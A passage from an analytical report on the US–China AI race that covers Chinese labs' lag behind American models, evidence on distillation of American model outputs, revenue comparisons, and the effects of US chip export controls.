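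Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, but they seem to hold them back for less time. In an interview in Huxiu's *美国AI研究员Nathan Lambert中国行* (2026), the American researcher Nathan Lambert, who had visited the Chinese laboratories before K3 came out, put the American lead on standard benchmarks at six to nine months. He thought the lead was larger in real use, but that quick Chinese releases made the gap between publicly available models smaller than the benchmark scores suggested. Public releases are therefore the relevant comparison for buyers, but assessing what a laboratory could do in secret requires knowing about its unreleased models.

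The age of the model that a follower has just matched is also a poor guide to how long the next match will take. K3 matched American models that were about five months old, but Mythos Preview was a large jump beyond those. scaling01 extends the trends of individual companies and estimates that Moonshot will match Mythos Preview on 23 December 2026 and Zhipu on 31 December, 8.6 and 8.8 months after Mythos Preview was announced. The trend for China's best models as a group gives 11 months. K3.1 Pro's results against Mythos 5 suggest that these forecasts are too long for hacking, but they are weak evidence about general ability.

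A forecast like this assumes that American laboratories keep improving their models and Chinese ones keep learning from them, so it differs from catch-up time and doesn't answer tilmanr and Schaeffer's question about a slowdown. The measured lag is only one input to that answer, and the more careful estimates of it for 2026 range from about four to eight months. That range leaves the share of copying in Gan's model very uncertain.

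### Followers other than China

France is the only other follower whose lag is easy to estimate from Epoch AI's scores. Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, scored 134.9. The frontier had passed that level between June and September 2024, so the French model was about eight to eleven months behind. DeepSeek's R1 had also already scored more than 4 points higher. The margin of error for Mistral's score is so wide that its lower end falls below GPT-4's score from March 2023. Mistral Medium 3 was also a medium-sized model, so Mistral might have been able to build a better one.

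Comparable figures for South Korea, Japan, the Gulf states and India are hard to find. Their governments announce budgets and data centres, which don't show how good each country's models are.

Country labels can also mislead. Epoch AI's data list Google DeepMind's Gemini models under both the United States and Britain, which makes Britain partly a leader, though without Gemini it would hardly be in the race. In July, scaling01 found that one American company, Google, was behind the best Chinese laboratories on the Artificial Analysis index. China's lag was mostly behind Anthropic and OpenAI, so its size depends heavily on what those two companies do.

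## What followers take from the leader, and what they do to its profits

Chinese laboratories compete with Anthropic and OpenAI and also learn from them. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that how much they learn matters more for a slowdown than how far behind they are, but nobody has measured this learning well. Three American agencies call distillation the core of Chinese AI development, while some engineers think Chinese companies would do nearly as well without it.

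### Separating borrowed progress from home-grown progress

In principle, researchers could measure each kind of borrowing by taking it away and seeing how much worse the follower does.

| What the follower uses | How to measure its contribution | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers and open code | Retrain a model without the borrowed method and see how much more compute it needs | Chinese and American papers build on each other |
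| Distillation | Train the same model with and without the leader's outputs | Only the developer has the data, and training is expensive |
| Returning researchers | Compare laboratories before and after they hire from the leader | Good laboratories attract good people anyway |
| Espionage | Count court cases | Most successful thefts never reach a court |
| The leader's models as research tools | Give them to some teams at random and compare the teams' progress | The follower would have to run the trial |

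Followers probably learn less from papers than they did, since the leading American laboratories now publish little about their best models. They can also learn from returning researchers, but Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and guesses that pay is part of the reason. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A few returnees with the right experience could still teach a laboratory a great deal.

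The evidence on espionage is mostly anecdotal. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) gives one example, the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

Chinese engineers also use American models as tools. MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and check its own software, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. Such help is easy to overlook because it leaves no trace in the finished model.

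tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and because American companies could do something about it. It's also the channel with the most evidence.

### How much Chinese laboratories have distilled

In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to a committee of the House of Representatives accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of extracting its models' abilities through "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", according to Mahmood's testimony to the same committee. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Nathan Lambert estimates at 150 to 400 billion tokens. Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, or about 1 to 2.5 billion tokens by the same method. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, collects these figures and points out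 that they cover only the campaigns that companies noticed and chose to disclose.

It's hard to say whether 400 billion tokens is a lot. Epoch AI estimates that the worked examples used to fine-tune R1 total about 6.4 billion tokens. If the three companies split Anthropic's total equally, each would have 8 to 21 times that amount. But 400 billion is less than 3% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pre-train its V3 model.

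CNAS argues that competent companies in a cutthroat market would not keep distilling if it weren't worthwhile. When Anthropic released a new model during one distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This is good evidence that distillation is worth what it costs, but it costs little. *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (Thompson, 2026) reports that OpenAI charges $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, 400 billion tokens would cost $12 million. A large training run costs hundreds of millions, so a company would spend $12 million on distillation even for a fairly small improvement.

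The American agencies went further in September 2026, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu AI of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies wanted the data, but not how much the data improved their models.

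NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but some of the dates don't fit. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, yet the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain some of the entries, but it could hardly have distilled GPT-5 by mid-2025. The agencies also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek's paper had already said that the figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research, which was probably a much bigger omission.

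Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", and the administration accused Moonshot of using it to copy Anthropic's Fable model when building Kimi K3. The agencies repeated the accusation in September. But scaling01 points out that Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before K3 appeared. If a large training run takes about three months, Moonshot must have finished most of K3's pre-training before it could query Fable. Fable's answers could still have improved the final stages of training, and Moonshot may have used older Claude models earlier.

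*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to "high-level scientific and technological self-reliance". DeepSeek gave a more detailed answer in 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. The company said it had not deliberately included OpenAI's outputs when pre-training the model underneath R1, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. That statement doesn't cover DeepSeek's later models or the outputs of other American developers' models.

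### Why copied answers are only part of the training

Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and fine-tuning teaches it to imitate good solutions. Distilled answers are useful in both stages. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, the model tries problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that the biggest gains come from this last stage, because the model learns from its own attempts, and that training on copied attempts at this stage can even do harm. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other companies' models.

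DeepSeek's method for reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows where distilled answers help. The model tries the same problem several times, and attempt *i* receives the score

(rᵢ − average r) ÷ standard deviation of r,

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. If all eight fail, they are all equally bad and the model learns nothing from that problem.

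Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 1% of the time. If it makes eight attempts at each one, it will succeed at least once on 8% of the problems. If training on a stronger model's solutions (distillation) raises its success rate to 10%, that share becomes 57%. The model can then improve without further distillation.

A laboratory can also get started on its own by having its model make many more attempts and training it on the few that succeed. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without any worked examples, and it scored 71.0% on a mathematics competition where the full R1 scored 79.8%. The experiment isn't a perfect test, because the underlying model had been trained on those AI-written web pages, but it is strong evidence that a follower can develop reasoning without copying it step by step.

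However, the extra attempts use compute, which Chinese laboratories are short of. Epoch AI has gathered some evidence, which it calls patchy, on how much compute distillation saves. The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 needed several times less pre-training compute than usual to reach a given score on a science test, and at least hundreds of times less on a mathematics test. Olmo 3, an American open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Other improvements contributed to this result, so it gives an upper limit on distillation's savings.

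Beren's argument is strongest for mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is weaker for long tasks such as translating a large program into another programming language while keeping all its features. CNAS describes a second use of American models for such tasks, grading the follower's attempts. A company that lost access would need its own grader, and a weaker grader might reward bad work.

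Beren and CNAS also disagree about how easily China could replace the data it gets from American models. American laboratories pay companies such as Scale AI to hire mathematicians, doctors and other experts who write out solutions. Beren regards this as distilling from humans, and thinks Chinese laboratories copy American models mainly because it is cheaper and less trouble than hiring experts, of whom China has plenty. CNAS says the Chinese industry for expert data is underdeveloped, which may be because companies rely on distillation. Both could be right, since China could build such an industry but would need time to do it.

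The most plausible view lies between Beren's and the agencies'. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that distillation shortens the expensive last stretch from a strong base model to one near the frontier, and that Chinese laboratories need good researchers and a good base model to get that far. Anthropic, which has an interest in stopping distillation, also describes Chinese researchers as world-class and blames their lag on a shortage of compute.

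### What American developers have taken from China

As a model writes a long answer, it stores data about all the earlier text so that it doesn't have to process that text again. This data can fill most of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses it, so the same chip can serve more users. GRPO saves compute in training by comparing the model's attempts with each other, which removes the need for a second large model to estimate how good each one is.

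Chinese laboratories have also reduced the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others to decide which are relevant. For a text of 100,000 tokens, this can take about 10 billion comparisons. If the model compares each token with only the 5,000 most relevant ones, the number falls to 500 million, though finding the relevant ones also takes some computation. Brendan Burke, an analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, says that Chinese methods cut these calculations by about a factor of ten. He thinks Chinese researchers found them because they couldn't just buy more chips, as American laboratories did at first.

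American developers have used this work. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 with a method based on GRPO. *America First* says that several Chinese techniques have become central to the design of American laboratories' models. This is plausible but hard to check, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their designs. The use of whole Chinese models is easier to see. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. An ability can therefore pass from an American model to a Chinese one through distillation, and back into an American product.

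Efficiency helps explain how Chinese companies do so much with few chips, but not why they stay so close to the frontier. Once they publish a method, a lab with ten times the compute can use it too and keep its lead. Distillation mainly helps whoever is behind, which is why Epoch AI thinks it explains more of the catching up than any other method, though the measurements are poor.

### Prices and revenue

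Open-weight models are free to download but not to run. Thompson separates the one-time cost of developing a model from the cost of the chips and electricity used for each answer. A customer who downloads Kimi K3 avoids only the development cost. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 reportedly uses many more tokens than Sol. If K3 uses 40,000 output tokens for an answer that takes Sol 20,000, the output costs 60 cents with either model.

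Older Chinese models save customers more. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin tracks how businesses use AI, told Fortune that models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi 2.6 handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost. If all tasks cost the same, a business that moved those tasks from an American model to a Chinese one would cut its bill by 60%, and the American supplier would lose three-quarters of its revenue from that customer.

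Few customers seem to have done this so far. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports September estimates of annual recurring revenue (a recent month's revenue projected over a year), most of them by the research firm Rhodium Group.

| Company | Annual recurring revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
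| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Zhipu AI | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion |

The two American companies earn ten times as much as the six Chinese ones combined. Investors expect some of this gap to last. The valuations in the same report imply that OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth about $1.4 trillion, and Moonshot about $50 billion. But investors paid more per dollar of revenue for Moonshot, and especially for DeepSeek, than for the American companies, so they presumably expect the two Chinese companies to grow faster.

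Revenue understates how much people use Chinese models, since anyone with enough chips can run one without paying its developer. Usage figures overstate it. Several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, are Chinese, but Epoch AI warns that most Claude users probably don't go through OpenRouter.

The pressure may also have only just begun. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic so much money. Moonshot and Zhipu released those models in July and August, so the September figures could hardly show their full effect.

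In *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, venture investor Wu (2026) compares Chinese models to Chinese air conditioners, which sell because they are cheap and good enough. Wu expects the models to reduce profits on premium AI, but notes that China's factories kept what they learned, while much of the learning from adapting an open-weight model stays with the customer. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* also leaves open whether the Chinese companies' business models will last. A follower that gives away its models may reduce the leader's profits without earning enough to pay for much research of its own.

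So far a lead of a few months has remained extremely valuable. In Gan's model of three laboratories, immediate copying removes the reason to race because nobody can get ahead. Copying in the real market is much too slow to have that effect, and customers still pay heavily for the best model.

### How American companies have responded

American companies are spending far more on data centres and releasing models quickly, but they would probably do both without Chinese competition, because they also compete with each other. In the seven weeks before Kimi K3, Anthropic released Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. These releases cannot have been responses to K3, though the companies may have expected a strong Chinese model sooner or later. The clearest sign of price competition is that companies have been giving users extra allowances, which Cloutier and colleagues mention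 as one benefit of the contest for customers.

Companies' decisions to withhold are easier to connect to followers. Many American developers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, partly because it makes good training material. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies also subtly change their models' answers to suspected distillers, which could harm honest customers who are wrongly suspected. A company could protect itself better by keeping its best model private, as Anthropic did for a while with Mythos Preview. But Anthropic and OpenAI earn money by selling access, so the more thoroughly they keep a model from followers, the less they can earn from it.

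The White House has tried to target covert distillation without restricting open-weight models in general. According to Axios, Kratsios defended legitimate distillation as vital to developing smaller, more efficient models.

### If the leader's public progress stopped

If American companies released nothing new, Chinese laboratories could keep distilling the models already on sale until their own were about as good, so they might not slow much in the first few months. After that they would have no better answers to copy. Reinforcement learning could take them further, because a model that learns from its own attempts can surpass the model it copied. But it would use a lot of compute, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one.

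Chinese laboratories would also no longer learn from products such as o1 which ideas work, so they would have to pay for more failed experiments. Blocking distillation doesn't have this effect, because a rival can learn that something is possible just by reading about a product.

If American companies kept improving their models in secret, Chinese models could catch up with the public American models while the gap with the secret ones grew. *America First* suggests measuring what share of each foreign release comes from the public abilities of American models. That would help predict what happens when releases stop, but not how much still gets out through theft or researchers who change jobs.

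The US crackdown on distillation partly tests how much Chinese developers depend on it. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States restricted chips and cracked down on distillation. In Gan's model, the lag is inversely proportional to the speed of diffusion in the long run. If the lag rose from its average of seven months to nine, and chips played no part, diffusion would have slowed by about 22%. That would be a serious loss, but smaller than one would expect if Chinese development relied mainly on distillation and the crackdown stopped most of it.

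The chip restrictions make the result harder to interpret, but lost distillation and a shortage of compute should have somewhat different effects. If lost distillation is the main problem, Chinese models should fall behind first in long coding and agent tasks, where American models are most useful as graders. A shortage of compute should also slow their progress in mathematics, where a lab can check the answers itself but still needs compute to generate the attempts.

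## What export controls have done

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But by one estimate, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad made up just over half of the compute available to Chinese companies around the end of 2025. The American government did not restrict most renting until November 2026, so the evidence mainly shows the effects of partial controls.

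### Four years of rules

The first rule covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips, and it defined an advanced chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that calculated about as fast as the restricted A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s in a year.

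| Date | What the United States did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted the A100, H100 and similar chips | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Restricted the A800 and H800 | Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which are slow at training but good at running models |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | Chinese companies had already stockpiled over 10 million stacks of it |
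| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, then relented in July | Smuggling surged, and China later restricted H20 imports itself |
| December 2025 | Decided to allow sales of the H200, over six times as fast as the H20 | Chinese regulators held up the deals |
| November 2026 | Restricted chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Existing data centres have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence |

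American officials approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies in May 2026, according to Forkast, but the buyers also needed their own government's permission. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still called successful shipments highly uncertain.

The November rule requires suppliers to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The limit equals roughly 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. Chinese companies would need over 1,300 separate data centres, each just under the limit, to replace the computing power ChinaTalk thinks they rent, so giving a false customer name is probably a more practical way round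 the rule.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. It formally ends a Biden plan for worldwide chip licensing, which the Trump administration had refused to enforce.

### Can better methods replace chips?

If a fast follower can easily copy methods, compute becomes its main constraint, and chip controls tighten that constraint. The controls matter less if the follower can distil the leader's models or use methods that need very little compute.

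Researchers had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If every laboratory achieved reductions that large, a chip shortage would soon stop mattering for any fixed level of ability. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested where the reductions came from by removing recent improvements from a small Transformer and measuring how much more compute it needed to do equally well. Together, the improvements they tested, including the Transformer itself, cut compute by a factor of only 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the main earlier design.

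They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a low standard and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to the scale of large training runs in 2023 gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. At that scale, a better balance between model size and training text saves another factor of 3.7, and smaller improvements save 2.6. The combined saving is about 3,360-fold, which is less than the earlier estimate. For a training run about a million times smaller, it is only about 20-fold.

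The best methods have therefore helped most where compute was already plentiful. Between those two scales, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the saving by an average of 2.3. In 2023, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's chips was thus as disadvantaged as a laboratory with a twenty-third of its rival's chips would have been using 2012 methods. This is good evidence that better algorithms do not make chips unimportant.

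A laboratory with few chips may also drop good ideas, because a method that works well only at large scale can look ordinary in a small experiment. A follower can avoid that mistake by watching which methods the leader adopts, as long as the leader reveals them. So a chip shortage should hurt a follower's own research more than its copying.

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments have two main weaknesses as a test of controls. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, and Kimi K3 has almost 100,000 times as many, so a small error in the trend would greatly change the results. The experiments also stop at 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning and distillation. For distillation, the best available estimate is still Epoch AI's guess that it cannot make up for a tenfold shortage.

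*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation. Developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected to have ever more compute. Laboratories that expect to stay short of chips would look for different methods, and the Chinese work on attention methods that use less compute fits this. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up. It finds that scale-dependent savings don't prevent this in the long run, though secrecy about methods could slow it considerably.

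### The compute balance

Analysts compare stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's top speed by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk added up every source of Chinese compute it could find.

| Source | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
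| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst worked from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models and reached nearly the same total. The agreement is reassuring, but both analysts made many guesses.

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the time. IFP, an American think tank, says about 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, which would be 15 million. That is about five times what Chinese companies could use, or eight times what they could use without the chips they rent. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites a study that puts the American advantage at 11 to one if Washington tightens its controls.

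The smuggling figure may be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated about 530,000 from chips that left legal supply chains, using indictments and press investigations, and about 700,000 from the number of dealers in China and how much they sold. The known cases alone add up to nearly 300,000. In the largest, American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

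Chinese buyers also respond to new controls by turning to smuggled chips, which replace some of the lost compute at a higher price and without Nvidia's technical support. In the roughly three months after the United States restricted the H20, dealers reportedly sold over $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips in China.

Chinese companies seem able to train large models on chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data abroad, but a training run exchanges most of its data inside the data centre. Anthropic also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in Southeast Asia. There were chips to rent, too. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents are available to rent.

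Kimi K3 convinced many people that export controls had failed, but it is also the most important example of a model that may owe part of its success to gaps in those controls. The American government says that Moonshot, its developer, bought systems with Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips and rented foreign data centres to help train its models (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*).

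### Huawei against Nvidia

What tighter controls could achieve depends on how many chips China can make. Anthropic says that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The figures come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which makes the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei will produce 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. The percentage falls even as Huawei's output doubles because Nvidia makes more and faster chips each year.

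Epoch AI reaches a similar result with a more detailed model. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output would come to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million.

The main bottleneck is memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of AI processors a year if they made nothing else on their advanced lines. But most AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies have only begun to make. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year use the Chinese version. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and most of the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

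Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. The memory restrictions of December 2024 may therefore be among the most effective export controls, although they have had little visible effect so far.

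Nvidia, which wants to sell chips in China, disagrees. A spokesperson told The Wire China that Chinese models designed to run on Chinese hardware prove that China can make competitive AI systems. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a stronger example, Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is true, China can already train large models without Nvidia, though it would probably still have far too few chips to train and serve many of them. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, but went back to Nvidia's.

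### Signs of a shortage

Chinese executives generally say that they need more American chips. Anthropic quotes one at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of obtaining them "huge, really huge". A company that is behind has a reason to blame its supplies, but Moonshot's behaviour also suggests a shortage. In July, it stopped taking new subscribers for Kimi K3 because it lacked the compute to serve them, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026).

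The November rule has prompted more specific warnings. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot's plans, who say the company now releases a major model every six months but would expect to need a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. If each new model were still as close to the frontier at release, a one-year cycle would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, because its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three.

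Zhipu AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of the newspaper's sources attributes the delay partly to American defences against distillation and says the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters but, according to the company, performs like a model with 2 to 3 trillion. The newspaper's accounts are anonymous and come from companies that might want the rule relaxed, though the missed release date is easier to verify.

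The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips also fell, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, while data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. A one-month fall could have other causes, but we would expect one if Chinese companies were losing access.

Chip controls also give laboratories a reason to copy more from American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed over 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of these models' outputs, partly to offset the shortage of chips. Restricting chips without protecting models therefore leaves laboratories an obvious way to compensate.

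The effect of the controls could be large, although none of this evidence directly measures how far behind China would be without them. If Chinese companies had bought a fifth of Nvidia's output in 2026, they would have gained 4.6 million H100-equivalents in one year, well over their entire estimated stock. TrendForce cites a Council on Foreign Relations estimate that 3 million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

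### Lost sales and lost research

The best measurements of the cost of export controls cover the American companies that had to stop selling. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) identified 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes on American export control lists and used a database of business relationships to find their American suppliers. It then compared those suppliers with similarly sized companies in the same industries that did not sell to the listed customers.

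When the US government added a Chinese customer to its export control list, the supplier's shares fell by about 2.5% more than market movements would explain. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and suppliers lost $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits and employment later fell relative to similar companies, and banks lent to them on tighter terms. Over the following three years, they did not replace the lost Chinese customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries.

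The listed Chinese companies found new suppliers at home and bought more from existing foreign suppliers that the American rules did not cover. For example, they bought more chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML until the Netherlands restricted those sales several years later.

The comparison is careful, and the loss to suppliers is probably real. But most of the evidence predates the AI chip rules and covers many products besides AI chips. Share prices also reflect the losses investors expected, which can differ from companies' actual losses. Crosignani and colleagues find no significant fall in the suppliers' capital spending, so their results don't show that controls made American companies invest less in new technology.

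Critics worry most that lost sales will leave American chip companies with less money for research. These companies spent 17.7% of their revenue on research in 2024, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Semiconductor Export Controls*. Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the 2025 ban. At that rate, about $3.2 billion from those sales would have gone to research. The same article reports a forecast by ITIF, a technology think tank, that losing the Chinese market would eliminate over 80,000 jobs in the American chip industry and nearly 500,000 elsewhere. That forecast assumes a complete break with China, which is far broader than controls on AI chips.

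IFP has a good reply in the case of the most advanced chips. Factories cannot make enough of them, so a chip made for China usually means one fewer for an American customer. The 250,000 H200s that Nvidia had made for China probably took capacity away from American orders. As long as the shortage lasts, Nvidia loses little by not selling to China. The reply doesn't apply to companies that sell older chips or chipmaking equipment, who may have no other buyers.

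CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* adds that technological leadership depends on how American companies do relative to foreign ones. On this view, a lost sale does much less harm if nobody else can make it. Crosignani and colleagues' finding about foreign suppliers shows how often another supplier could have made the sale.

### Self-sufficiency

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the 2022 restrictions destroyed Chinese developers' trust in Nvidia as a supplier and made it rational to try other chips first. TrendForce expects Chinese designs to take nearly 90% of China's market for high-end AI chips this year. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) say tighter restrictions reduce China's access to advanced chips in the short term but give it more reason to develop its own.

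The effect is probably real. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's, and Epoch AI thinks that having China's best laboratories as demanding customers could help Huawei improve it. But a 90% share is weak evidence of self-sufficiency when the whole market is short of chips.

Selling China more chips also might not stop its effort to build its own chip industry. Its large programmes to do so began years before the export controls on AI chips. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 and later the H200, the Chinese government held them up, which suggests it doesn't want Chinese companies to keep relying on Nvidia.

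Whether export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking matters less than when the extra chips would arrive. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China's production of high-bandwidth memory grows 18-fold by the end of 2030. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. So if the most important AI advances come before 2030, controls gain time when it matters, but if they come in the late 2030s, controls may have helped create a stronger rival by then.

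### Allies and agreements

Controls work badly if other countries sell what the United States withholds. In the 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machines. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) uses the case to introduce the difficulty of controlling exports to China. CEPA's *H200* draws a different lesson from the period, saying that the United States then tightened its own rules so much that American machine-tool makers went out of business, leaving the country dependent on foreign suppliers. Controls may have contributed, but Japanese competitors were also taking those companies' customers in the United States.

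Allies have been slow to cooperate. CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* says European governments and industry groups are reluctant to give the European Commission more power over national security, and warns of heavy costs to European companies. The November rule could cause new friction in Southeast Asia, where countries had attracted data centres partly because Chinese companies wanted to rent them. The exemption for American buyers makes the rule look less like a pure security measure.

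It is much harder to establish whether controls have made China less willing to agree on limits to AI. Hostility raises the danger in most race models, and official language can add to that hostility. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces a rule about renting chips in terms that could easily persuade Chinese officials that the United States is trying to monopolise superintelligence. Anthropic argues instead that Chinese experts will engage more productively on safety if the United States has a large lead. There is little evidence for either view. In Gan's model, a follower that does less of its own research catches up more slowly during a joint pause, which gives some support to controls.

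Smuggling creates a more practical problem for an agreement, because inspectors would have to account for chips that arrived in secret, and estimates of their number differ by more than a factor of five. A country that had bought its chips openly could more easily prove that it was complying.

### Could the lead grow to 12 to 24 months?

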